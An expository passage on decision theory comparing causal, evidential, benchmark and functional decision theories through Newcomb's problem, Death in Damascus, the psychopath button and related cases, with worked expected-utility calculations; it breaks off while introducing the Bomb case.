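Howard Sobel and James Joyce define CDT with a technique called imaging, which moves probability between possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. To image on an act, we move the probability of each world in which the agent does something else to the most similar world in which she performs the act. If no single world is the most similar, we divide the probability among several. Conditional probability instead discards the worlds in which she does something else and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

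Take an agent in Newcomb's problem who thinks that she is equally likely to take one box or two, and that the predictor is 99% accurate. There are four kinds of world to consider:

| World | Her credence | Conditional on one-boxing | Imaged on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million there | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| One box, nothing there | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Two boxes, million there | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
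| Two boxes, nothing there | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

When we image on one-boxing, we move the probability of each two-boxing world to the one-boxing world with the same contents, because her choice does not affect what is in the box. We therefore add the 0.495 for "two boxes, nothing there" to the 0.005 for "one box, nothing there". This makes one-boxing worth $500,000. Imaging on two-boxing in the same way makes two-boxing worth $501,000.

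Joyce thinks that imaging can handle cases in which even the chances are not definite. As Gallow reports, Joyce asks us to imagine having one more child than we ever actually do, and to consider the chance that she would have become a dentist. Joyce says there is no such chance, because nothing in the actual world settles it. Imaging does not require a definite chance here, unlike Lewis's dependency hypotheses. Where there are definite chances and the imaging follows them, Joyce's theory and Lewis's agree.

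A more recent version uses causal diagrams from statistics, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, traces it to work by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour in 1994. This version replaces P(O | A) with P(O | do(A)), the probability of the outcome if someone intervenes to make A happen. An intervention cuts every arrow into the act and leaves the arrows out of it. In the case of harmless smoking, cutting the arrow from the lesion to smoking removes the correlation between smoking and cancer, so an agent who enjoys smoking should smoke. In Newcomb's problem, cutting the arrow from the agent's character to her choice means that her choice carries no information about the prediction.

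### Where the recipe becomes disputed

With the formulas in this form, we can say exactly when the two theories can disagree. The news value of an act comes out the same however one divides the possibilities into states, so we can use dependency hypotheses as the states:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × V(A and K)

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

The sums differ only in the probabilities. If the act is no evidence about which dependency hypothesis is true, then P(K | A) = P(K) for every K, and the two sums are identical. An evidentialist and a causal theorist will then value the act equally. If this holds for all of the agent's options, the two theorists will give her the same advice.

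Subtracting one line from the other gives the size of any disagreement:

V(A) − U(A) = Σ [P(K | A) − P(K)] × V(A and K).

For the agent in the last table, this is +$490,000 for one-boxing and −$490,000 for two-boxing. The evidentialist counts $490,000 in favor of one-boxing because it is a good sign, and $490,000 against two-boxing because it is a bad one. A causal theorist thinks the agent should make neither adjustment.

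Ahmed's bet on a horse race meets this condition, but the student's case may not. If his decision to study is no evidence about which row of his table he is in, the theories agree. But suppose the students who study tend to be the able ones, who would pass either way. Then studying is also evidence of ability, and part of the gap in pass rates between those who study and those who don't comes from ability rather than from studying. A causal theorist will leave that part out of the calculation, while an evidentialist will count it unless the student already knows how able he is.

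Causal and evidential decision theory can give the same advice even when an act is evidence about a dependency hypothesis. If the predictor is right 50.02% of the time, one-boxing is slight evidence that the million is there, but both theories still favour taking two boxes because his accuracy is below the 50.05% needed for evidential theory to favour one. The theories disagree only when the evidence an act provides is strong enough to outweigh whatever the act would achieve.

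### The friend who can see into the box

To persuade an evidentialist, a causal theorist needs an argument that does not start from either formula. One of the best goes back to Nozick, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents a version of it. The agent has a friend who knows what is in the boxes and has agreed to signal secretly whether she should take one box or both. If the opaque box is empty, the friend will signal "both", so that the agent at least gets $1,000. If it holds the million, the friend will again signal "both", so that she gets $1,001,000. The agent therefore knows what the friend would advise without seeing the signal, and she can follow that advice even if she has no such friend.

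The argument relies on a principle about deferring to people who share one's ends and know more. A case from Spencer and Wells shows that this principle must be worded carefully. An agent must choose one of three boxes. The middle one contains $9. One of the others contains $10 and the other is empty, but she doesn't know which. A friend who could see inside would never advise the middle box, but the agent should take it. So it is not always wrong to choose an option that a better-informed friend would certainly reject. The principle has to be that she should follow the friend's advice when she knows what it would be, as she does in Newcomb's problem but not in the three-box case.

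Evidentialists reject the principle even in this form, and they can point out that it depends on what the friend knows. Suppose the student has a friend with a crystal ball, who can see whether he will pass but not what would have happened if he had acted differently. Whichever result she sees, she may reason that studying is wasted effort and tell him not to study. That is bad advice, so we have to limit the facts a friend may base her advice on. A causal theorist will allow only facts that the agent's act does not influence, including the contents of the box. An evidentialist will exclude the contents, because he allows only facts about which the act is no evidence.

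The reply is consistent, but it commits an evidentialist to saying that the agent should take one box even after the friend at the boxes, who knows the contents and wants her to be as rich as possible, has advised her to take both. The friend would give the same signal in either case, so it gives her no information about the contents and leaves her news values unchanged. Ignoring that advice is harder to defend than refusing to look inside, which she could at least explain as protection against her own later choice.

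### Actual value and what we expect of it

Spencer and Wells turn the thought behind the friend into an argument without a friend. They define the actual value of an option as the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. An agent usually does not know which option has the highest actual value, and has to rely on her credences. In Newcomb's problem, she knows that it is two-boxing, although she does not know whether two-boxing is worth $1,000 or $1,001,000. She would still know it if she supposed that she was going to take both boxes. Spencer and Wells argue that when an agent's knowledge is stable in this way, rationality requires her to choose the option that she knows to be best. (They do not rely on the usual dominance argument, because they think that its main principle fails for some choices that undermine themselves.)

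An evidentialist therefore has to deny that actual value makes an option objectively right. In conversation, Arif Ahmed suggested an alternative, called e-actual value. An option's e-actual value is the value an agent would expect it to have if she knew every fact about which her choice is no evidence. In Newcomb's problem, her choice is evidence about the contents of the opaque box, so she is not assumed to know them, and one-boxing has the higher e-actual value.

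Spencer and Wells object that this gives strange results elsewhere. In the three-box case, suppose the $10 is in the right-hand box and the agent thinks she is slightly intuitive, so she is a little more confident that a box contains the $10 if she supposes that she will pick it. Her choice is then weak evidence about where the $10 is, so its actual location doesn't count towards e-actual value. The middle box, which contains $9, therefore has the highest e-actual value. It may well be the sensible choice for someone in her position, but it is hard to believe that it is objectively the best one when the box next to it contains $10.

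Another response is to give up the idea that options have objective values. In *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, Ahmed and Spencer (2019) argue that this idea is incompatible with EDT. If both were true, an agent could be certain that an option was objectively the best and still not be permitted to choose it. Ahmed and Spencer disagree about the lesson, and one of them is inclined to give up objective values. Schwarz thinks that this would cause problems in ethics too. He argues that, on any theory that favours one-boxing, a morally perfect agent could be irrational for choosing an act that she knows she morally ought to choose.

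Andrew Bacon (2022) makes a more general argument for CDT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he shows that only someone who follows CDT maximizes the expectation of actual value, which he takes to be the basic quantity for guiding action. The formulas make it clear why EDT does not do this. If av(A) is the actual value of A, then

U(A) = Σ v × P(av(A) = v)

V(A) = Σ v × P(av(A) = v | A),

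where v runs over the values that A might have. The first line is simply the agent's expectation of av(A). The second is her expectation of it on the supposition that she chooses A. In Newcomb's problem, the actual value of two-boxing is certain to be $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, so her expectation of it must be $1,000 higher too. EDT can reverse the order because it uses one set of probabilities to assess one-boxing and another to assess two-boxing.

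An evidentialist can accept all of this mathematics but deny that the plain expectation should guide action. She can say that an agent will receive an option's actual value only if she chooses it, so the agent should estimate that value on the supposition that she does. A causal theorist will answer that a choice compares options available in the same situation, and that changing the probabilities from one option to the next compares different situations. Bacon's argument does not settle this. It mainly shows that causal theorists can simply say their "expected utility" is the expectation of actual value, while evidentialists have to say that theirs is an expectation of something else or a different kind of expectation.

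### Does the theory value effects?

"Actual value" is defined by what would happen if the agent performed the act, not by what the act would cause. Yet people often summarize CDT as choosing the act with the best effects, and Lewis himself began his 1981 paper by speaking of what will "tend to cause good results". In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Hedden (2023) argues that these are two different theories. He thinks the better one ranks acts by what would probably happen if the agent performed them, and should be called counterfactual decision theory.

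In one of his cases, an agent wants a window broken and sees that someone else's rock is about to break it. If she throws her own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window instead. Her throw would then cause what she wants, but the window will break even if she doesn't throw, so throwing would be wasted effort.

In another case, an act need not cause good results to be worth choosing. An agent has an hour before dinner and can go for a walk or sit at home. She likes walking. She also hopes for cake rather than jelly at dinner, but her choice does not affect which she gets. Going for a walk does not cause her to go for a walk, but it gives her something she wants. *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* makes a similar point about a man who cares about speaking the truth. A theory that counted only the causal consequences of an utterance would wrongly treat his wish to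 speak the truth as irrelevant to what he should say.

Gallow replies that the standard versions of CDT already handle these cases, so the theory needs no new name. He distinguishes causing an event from influencing whether it happens. The agent's throw would cause the window to break, but whether she throws has no influence on whether it breaks. He argues that the founders of CDT mostly wrote about influence and control, and only occasionally slipped into talking about causes and effects.

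Lewis's formula multiplies P(K) by the value of the act and K together, so it includes the value of the walk itself. Suppose a walk and cake together are worth 4 to her, a walk or cake alone is worth 2, and having neither is worth 0. If cake and jelly are equally likely, the walk is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3 and staying at home is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, so she should go for the walk.

Hedden's third case is a bet about the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe, and Gallow's answer to it depends on how counterfactuals work in a deterministic world. In the other two cases, Hedden and Gallow agree about what the agent should do, and Hedden accepts that she should not throw the rock according to every existing version of CDT. His criticism of the slogan is fair, but it does not show that Lewis or Skyrms held a different theory from the one he prefers. The criticism does help explain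 what causal theorists count as a means to an end. Throwing the rock would cause the end but does not serve it, because nothing would go better if she threw. The walk is part of what she wants, so it serves an end even though it does not cause it.

Renaming the theory would also not give causal theorists the simplicity that evidentialists claim for their own view. If the counterfactuals can backtrack, the theory favours one-boxing, so its defenders still have to say which facts to hold fixed. They usually hold fixed whatever the agent's choice does not causally influence. But Lewis hoped to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals, so he had to pick out the right counterfactuals without mentioning causes.

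## Causal theories revised for choices that undermine themselves

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory (CDT) values taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking one, whatever credence the agent gives to the million being there. In some other problems, its ranking of the options depends on her credences about things she cannot influence. If those credences shift as she makes up her mind, CDT's advice can change as soon as she starts to follow it.

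### An appointment in Aleppo

The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper (1978) borrowed from literature in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. As *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* retells it, a man meets Death at a market in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man rides all night to Aleppo and finds Death waiting in the alley where he meant to hide. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

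In the decision problem, Death has already predicted where the man will be and is waiting there. The man knows this, and nothing he does now will make Death move. Suppose that he assigns survival a utility of 1 and death 0, that riding to Aleppo lowers his utility by 0.1, and that Death's predictions are always right.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| He rides to Aleppo | −0.1 | 0.9 |
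| He stays in Damascus | 1 | 0 |

Let x be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. Because Death is never wrong, x is also his credence that Death is in Aleppo. The causal expected utilities are:

- Aleppo: x × (−0.1) + (1 − x) × 0.9 = 0.9 − x
- Damascus: x × 1 + (1 − x) × 0 = x

If he is sure that he will stay, riding is worth 0.9 and staying is worth 0, so he should ride. If he is sure that he will ride, riding is worth −0.1 and staying is worth 1, so he should stay. The two options are worth the same when x, his probability of riding, is 0.45.

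According to evidential decision theory (EDT), he should stay in Damascus. His news values are −0.1 for riding and 0 for staying, since he can expect to die either way and may as well save the cost of the horse. (Functional decision theory also favours staying.)

The change of advice troubles Gallow mainly because it is predictable. The man can work out in advance that deciding to ride would convince him that Death is in Aleppo. If that conviction is a good reason to reconsider, he should have taken it into account before he decided.

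### The Psychopath Button

The man hunted by an infallible Death has no good options, but in 2007 Andy Egan published a case in which one option looks perfectly safe. An agent can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but not enough to die for it. As Schwarz sets out the case, she is highly confident that she is not a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button, though pressing it would not make her one.

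Suppose that pressing is worth 10 if she is not a psychopath and −100 if she is, and that not pressing is worth 0. Her credence that she is a psychopath is 95% given that she presses and 1% given that she doesn't. If she is sure that she won't press, pressing has a causal expected utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so it looks better than not pressing. If she is sure that she will press, its causal expected utility is 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5. In general, if x is her credence that she will press, the causal expected utility of pressing is 8.9 − 103.4x, which falls below zero when x passes about 8.6%.

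Egan concluded that CDT wrongly recommends pressing, but Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem does not already refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. Williamson (2021), in *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths*, likewise denies that the button case is a counterexample, given what causal theorists already accept about Newcomb problems. Anyone who takes both boxes has agreed to disregard bad news about facts her act cannot change, and whether she is a psychopath is such a fact.

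Still, a causal theorist could consistently ignore the bad news that comes with two-boxing and heed the bad news that comes with pressing. The news from two-boxing is about how much is in the opaque box, which the agent will receive whether or not she also takes the $1,000, whereas the news from pressing is that pressing would kill her.

### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey hoped to make EDT agree with CDT by adding a test he called ratifiability. The agent supposes that she has made a final decision to take an option, works out what her credences would then be, and checks whether that option still has the highest expected utility by those credences. She must be able to distinguish deciding from acting, because she has to imagine deciding on one box and then taking both.

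In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing passes the test, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whichever the agent has decided on. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jeffrey later conceded that the two theories still disagree in some cases, and that James Joyce thinks the motivation for the test is causal anyway. Paul Weirich and William Harper instead built the test into CDT. In their version, an option is ratifiable if it has the highest causal expected utility on the supposition that the agent takes it.

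The man in Damascus has no ratifiable option. If he supposes that he rides, staying looks better by 1.1, and if he supposes that he stays, riding looks better by 0.9. The agent with the button has no ratifiable option either, since pressing looks good if she supposes that she refrains.

A coin may help the man if Death can predict the toss but not its result. A fair coin is ratifiable if riding to Aleppo doesn't reduce his utility. If the ride reduces it by 0.1, the coin is no longer ratifiable, because when Death is equally likely to be in either city, riding is worth 0.4 and staying is worth 0.5, so he would do better to stay. He instead needs a device that sends him to Aleppo 45% of the time, and he must also be 45% confident that Death is there. Even this device doesn't help if Death always correctly predicts which city the man ends up in.

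Sometimes the test does select an option, but a bad one. In a case that Gallow takes from Brian Skyrms, an agent picks one of three shells, and an infallible predictor has already placed the money:

| | Predicted first | Predicted second | Predicted third |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the first | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| She takes the second | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| She takes the third | $0 | $10 | $9 |

Only the first shell is ratifiable, because if she takes it, she can be sure that the others are empty. If she takes the second, she will get $9 but know that there was $10 under the third. If she insists on a ratifiable option, she gives up $8 to avoid knowing that she could have had $1 more.

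### Letting the credences settle

Skyrms also treated deliberation as a process that takes time. The agent calculates expected utilities from her current credences, becomes a little more confident that she will take whichever option looks better, and calculates again. This assumes that she may have credences about her own acts, which some philosophers deny. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) illustrates the process with Death in Damascus.

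Suppose the man starts at x = 0.5. Riding is worth 0.4 and staying 0.5, so he leans towards staying. If x drops to 0.4, riding is worth 0.5 and staying 0.4, so he leans back towards riding. With small enough adjustments, he settles at x = 0.45, where each option is worth 0.45. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is worth more at every step, so the agent ends up certain that she will take both boxes.

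Joyce uses this picture to argue that Egan misapplies CDT. Neuteboom explains in *Would You Press a Button that Kills All Psychopaths?* that Egan understands the theory as advice to do whatever has the best expected outcome, holding fixed the agent's initial views about the likely causal structure of the world. Joyce objects to the word "initial". As the agent becomes more inclined to press, she gains evidence that she is a psychopath, and hence about what pressing would do. She gets this evidence without giving anything up, so she should not act on a calculation that leaves it out. Her deliberation starts from the figure of 8.9 and ends at a credence in pressing of about 8.6%, where pressing and refraining are both worth 0.

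This answers the charge that CDT simply recommends pressing, but it doesn't give Egan the verdict against pressing that he wanted. Frank Arntzenius agrees with Joyce that rational deliberation can end in a spread of credences over the options, and both accept that the agent may then regret whichever option she takes. Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the option's rationality, which Joyce denies. Bales (2020) defends CDT differently, arguing that Egan's objection fails if the options that decision theory evaluates are intentions.

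Settled credences can also lead an agent to take a bad risk. In a case that Gallow calls the Frustrator, box C contains $40, and the contents of boxes A and B depend on which box a predictor expected the agent to take. If she expected A, she put $100 in B and nothing in A. If she expected B, she did the reverse. If she expected C, she put $40 in each of the other two. Whichever box the agent takes, the predictor had an 80% chance of foreseeing it and a 10% chance of making each of the other two predictions. Deliberation can settle with the agent evenly divided between A and B, having ruled out C because it is worth only $40, while A and B are each worth $49 by the agent's credences. But as soon as the agent picks A or B, the agent should expect only $14 from it.

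Critics have built related cases in which agents who follow CDT predictably lose money. A causal theorist can reply that the $14 measures news value, which they never set out to maximise. But this reply is more awkward here than in Newcomb's problem, where the two-boxer could at least say that no other option would have made her richer. The agent who takes A will think that B would very probably have paid $100.

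Where deliberation ends may also depend on where it begins. Gallow replaces Death with a fairy godmother who has left cake in the city where she predicted the agent would go. Her predictions are right for 90% of people who go to Damascus and 60% of people who go to Aleppo. An agent who starts out more than 80% confident of going to Aleppo will find Aleppo more attractive, become surer of going there, and end up there with a 60% chance of cake. An agent who starts out below 80% will end up in Damascus with a 90% chance. Both choices are ratifiable, so ratifiability does not decide between them. The agent's initial credence is sometimes evidence of where the cake is. But when it has nothing to do with the prediction, it is hard to see why she should accept a lower chance of cake because of it.

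### Comparing acts within a state

The revisions so far keep CDT's formula and change the credences that go into it. Wedgwood's benchmark theory, presented in *Gandalf's solution to the Newcomb problem* (2013), changes the formula while trying to stay as close to CDT as Egan's cases allow. *A critique of benchmark theory* (Bassett 2015) describes the theory's underlying principle that we should judge how good an act is in a given state by comparing it only with the other acts in that state.

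Wedgwood sets a benchmark for each state and scores each act by how far its value in that state lies above or below the benchmark. He then averages each act's scores, weighting each state by its probability given the act, as an evidentialist would. In Schwarz's *Some Counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, the benchmark is the average value of the available options in the state.

In Newcomb's problem, the average payoff of the two options is $1,000,500 if the opaque box is full and $500 if it is empty. In both states, two-boxing pays $500 more than the average and one-boxing pays $500 less. The million cancels out of this comparison, so it no longer matters that one-boxing is evidence that the box is full, and the agent should take both boxes.

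In the Damascus case the benchmark is 0.45 in both states. If the man rides, Death is in Aleppo and riding scores −0.1 − 0.45 = −0.55. If he stays, Death is in Damascus and staying scores 0 − 0.45 = −0.45, so he should stay. With the numbers above, pressing the button scores −47.25 and refraining scores −4.45, so the agent should not press it, as Egan thought.

The familiar trouble with an average is that it depends on what else is on the menu. Suppose that there is a second road to Aleppo, which is worse than the first and costs 0.2. The man has no reason to take it, but it changes the benchmarks:

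| | Value, Death in Aleppo | Value, Death in Damascus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First road | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.33 |
| Second road | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.43 |
| Stay | 1 | 0 | −0.57 |
| Benchmark | 0.23 | 0.57 | |

Now he should ride to Aleppo by the first road. Adding a road that he should not take has reversed the advice, although the new road affects neither where Death is nor what the other options would bring. A defender could exclude from the average any options that nobody would take seriously, but would then need a way to identify them before knowing which options are good.

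### News about improvement

Gallow draws the distinction that the button seemed to call for. An act can give the agent news about what the world has already provided, such as the contents of a box, and she should ignore that. It can also give her news about how much it would improve on what the world has provided, and she should heed that. With two options A and B, the improvement news of A is

I(A, B) = Σ P(K | A) × [V(A and K) − V(B and K)],

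where the K's are the possible states outside her influence. She should choose the option with the better improvement news.

If she two-boxes, she learns that this makes her $1,000 richer than one-boxing would, and if she one-boxes, she learns that this makes her $1,000 poorer than two-boxing would. She should therefore two-box, however reliable the predictor is. For the man in Damascus, the improvement news is −0.1 − 1 = −1.1 if he rides and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 if he stays. Each act does worse than the alternative would have done, but staying does so by less, so he should stay. These figures are exactly twice Wedgwood's scores. Gallow credits David Barnett with showing that Wedgwood's theory agrees with Barnett's own when there are two options and the benchmark is an average. Barnett's theory ranks options in the same way as Gallow's.

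In Gallow's own version of the story, the advice is to ride to Aleppo rather than stay. The ride is free, and Death foresees 90% of trips to Damascus but only 60% of trips to Aleppo. If survival is worth 10, the improvement news is −2 for Aleppo, which is higher than the −8 for Damascus. The man doesn't have to estimate how likely he is to go, because the formula uses only probabilities conditional on each act.

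Comparing three or more options in pairs can produce a circle, in which an agent has reason to prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. Barnett accepts such circles, but Gallow thinks they are irrational. He measures the strength of each reason by the gap between the two options' improvement news. In one of his examples, the gaps are 115 for P over Q, 80 for Q over R, and 15 for R over P. The agent works down from the strongest reason and strikes out any preference that would complete a circle, which leaves P first, Q second and R third. Gallow adapted this procedure from a voting method by Nicolaus Tideman. Adding the second road to Aleppo creates no circle, and the man should still stay. The procedure also favours the $40 in the Frustrator, and the second or third shell over the first.

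A drawback of Gallow's theory is that it sometimes favours a dominated act. Spencer and Wells devised a case in which an agent points to a black or a white box and receives its contents. A predictor has put $100 in the box she expected the agent not to point to. She is infallible about people who point with the left hand, but no better than chance about people who point with the right. Using the right hand costs $1. Whatever the predictor did, pointing to a given box with the left hand therefore pays $1 more than pointing to it with the right. Yet an agent who uses the left hand is sure to get nothing, while one who uses the right has an even chance of $100. Gallow recommends using the right hand.

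This is awkward for a causal theorist, because dominance is the usual argument for taking both boxes. Gallow replies that there is always a reason against a dominated option, but here there is such a reason against every option, and "everyone's sin is no one's sin". The reasons form a circle, and the agent has to disregard one of the two weak ones, which concern only the fee. Newcomb's problem has two options and no circle, so nothing overrides the reason to take both boxes. Most people will probably agree with him about the right hand, but his reply means that dominance supports two-boxing only because no stronger reasons compete with it.

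### Whether a balance is advice

A traveller who finds two roads equally good has a reason to take the left one if someone offers her a dollar to do so. The man in Damascus also comes to regard his two options as equally good by deliberating, but adding a cost to the ride only lowers his credence that he will ride, and the options end up tied again. If the ride costs a fraction c of the value of survival, his credence in riding settles at (1 − c)/2, which is 50% when the ride is free, 45% when c is a tenth, and 25% when c is a half. He is certain to pay the cost if he rides, but it does not give him a reason to stay until it is as great as the value of survival.

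He still has to ride or stay, since a credence of 45% is not an action. Whichever he picks, he will no longer have the credences that made the options equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as an open question whether it can be rational to choose an option that deliberation has not ruled out but that is not ratifiable. Ahmed and Wedgwood hold that deliberation should settle on an option, so they reject Joyce's and Arntzenius's solution.

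Joyce can coherently answer that a theory of rational choice ranks options by the agent's credences and may rank two of them equally. In the Damascus case, a tie may even seem fitting, since neither city is safe. But this answer gives little help to an agent who asks which means to take. It permits him to give up a tenth of what his life is worth for a journey that he can be certain will not save it.

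Wedgwood and Gallow do tell him which means to take, but once he decides to stay, he will be sure that Death is in Damascus and that the ride would save his life. A friend who knew where Death was would tell him to ride. In Newcomb's problem, the friend would recommend both boxes whatever the agent had decided. But this friend's advice depends on the man's own choice, so he cannot work it out by imagining her and then follow it. A causal theorist can therefore defer to the friend in Newcomb's problem and still stay in Damascus.

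But doing so requires the conditional probabilities that causal decision theorists removed from their formula in order to recommend two-boxing. Wedgwood and Gallow use these probabilities only to weight differences between options, so the million does not count in favour of one-boxing. Rhys Borchert and Jack Spencer doubt that this restriction can hold. They argued in 2024 that solutions to the problem of unstable choices are hard to reconcile with taking both boxes.

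## Functional and updateless decision theory: choose the rule and not the single act

The theories so far assess one act at a time, at the moment of choice. But people can also gain or lose by what they are disposed to do later. In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers a woman $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable scanner will read her intention. If it detects the intention to drink, she will get the money in the morning and may keep it even if she doesn't drink. She would gladly accept a day's illness for the money. But by tomorrow afternoon drinking will gain her nothing, and if she knows tonight that she won't drink, she can hardly intend to.

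*Functional Decision Theory* gives a version of Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem in which a woman is dying in the desert and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't make her pay, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Suppose that she values her life at $1,000,000 and otherwise cares only about money. Once she is in the city, she knows that she has survived, and paying would cost her $1,000 and bring her nothing. Under both causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT), she should therefore keep the money. If she can foresee this, she can't honestly promise to pay. A hitchhiker who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, compared with $990,000 for one who would not.

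Causal theorists reply that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. In the desert, the hitchhiker should take a pill that would make her pay, because the pill would cause the driver to rescue her, but it does not follow that paying is rational once she is in the city. Parfit himself thought that a person can have good reason to make herself act irrationally. The reply is coherent and consistent with instrumental rationality, since taking the pill helps her survive and paying does not get her anything she wants. But a hitchhiker who has no pill and knows that she follows CDT will probably die in the desert.

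### Choosing the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a rational agent should not need the pill. They treat her way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, aims and observations as inputs and returns an act. More than one thing can compute the same function. Two calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If Newcomb's predictor works by modelling how the agent decides, his forecast matches her act for a similar reason.

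Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris shows would have written something else if it had shown something else. A coincidental similarity does not amount to subjunctive dependence. If that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green.

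Functional decision theory (FDT) puts this wider kind of dependence where CDT has causal dependence. In the notation of causal diagrams, an agent who has observed x should choose the act a that gives the highest value of:

CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E(V | …) is the expected value of the outcome, P is her credences, and G is a graph of what depends on what, which for FDT includes logical as well as causal dependence. A causal theorist intervenes on her physical act, while a functional decision theorist intervenes on the output of her decision function, so whatever depends on that output changes with it. A causal theorist also updates her credences on her observation x, while a functional decision theorist uses x only to identify which output she is choosing, namely the one her function returns for someone who sees x.

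In Newcomb's problem, intervening on the output of the decision function changes both the forecast and the act, so FDT values the two options as EDT does and favours taking one box. The two theories disagree about the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is harmless. The lesion does not compute anybody's decision function, so changing the output does not change the probability of cancer, and a functional decision theorist who enjoys smoking should smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with a test that a causal theorist can accept. She would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it were offered before the predictor made his forecast, but would refuse one to give up smoking, even before any cancer developed, because only the first would benefit her.

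FDT also gives stable advice in Death in Damascus. If the man's decision function returned "ride", Death would have forecast that too, so the man should stay and save the cost of the journey. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, riding costs the equivalent of $1,000, survival is worth $1,000,000, and for $1 the man can buy a truly random coin that gives him an even chance of escaping. According to FDT, he should obviously buy it. A causal theorist whose credences have settled in the way Joyce recommends values staying and riding at $499,500 each. He values tossing the coin at the same amount before paying for it, so he declines to buy it and dies.

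### Ignoring what one can see

The different treatment of observations matters in a variant of Newcomb's problem by Gary Drescher. Both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put in the million only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it there, and the agent can see it. According to both CDT and EDT, she should take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. The calculation in *Functional Decision Theory* runs differently. If she would take both boxes whenever the large one was empty, her options are worth:

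- Leaving the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Taking it: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she should leave the $1,000. Oddly, these sums give weight to the possibility of an empty box even though she can see that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and point out that the case has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, with the rescue corresponding to the million and paying the driver to leaving the $1,000. Anyone who would pay the driver but take both boxes has to explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that most of us think we would owe the driver the money, though the hitchhiker in the story does not have that reason to pay.

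In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, he gives the agent $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid him $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and he explains all this and asks for $100. Paying now can only make her poorer. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, compared with zero for a policy of refusing.

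An agent who follows Wei Dai's updateless decision theory of 2009 would pay. She picks the policy that is best by the credences she had before her observations, then does what it prescribes for what she sees. An agent who follows Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory of 2010 chooses the output of a computation but still updates on her observations, so she would keep her $100. A draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. Levinstein and Soares published the finished paper in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

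An updateless agent must judge policies from some starting point, but it is not obvious which one. Suppose the predictor uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and pays out if the digit is even. To someone who has not calculated the digit, it is as uncertain as a coin toss. Once she has calculated it, it is unclear whether she should still judge policies from her earlier ignorance. A better mathematician might never have been ignorant of the digit, and would then have no reason to pay.

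### Ties between policies

The formula above selects one act for one observation. In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would rather have the agent select a whole policy, though they think this makes a difference only when several agents are involved. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) gives an example. A thousand agents use the same deterministic decision procedure and cannot communicate. Each may pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, each non-volunteer receives $1 million and the volunteers receive nothing. If all the agents have the same information, they all act alike, so the best they can do is not volunteer.

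Now suppose each agent has a serial number from 1 to 1,000. The policy "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does" is worth almost $999,000 to an agent who does not yet know her number. The same is true with any other number in place of 1, so a thousand policies tie for first place. If all the agents break the tie in the same way, one of them loses a dollar and the rest become millionaires. If they break it in different ways, there may be several volunteers or none. FDT as published has no rule for ties. loops believes that nobody would volunteer under the version that selects single acts, because each agent would treat the decisions of agents with other numbers as independent of her own.

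The agents therefore need to share both a theory of rationality and an arbitrary habit, such as picking the lowest number, that nobody would call rational or irrational. An agent who learned that the habit selected her would no longer want to commit to FDT. loops compares her to someone in counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed.

### Bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which an agent who follows the best policy loses much more than a dollar. She must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. The predictor left a note saying that she forecast Right and so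 put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

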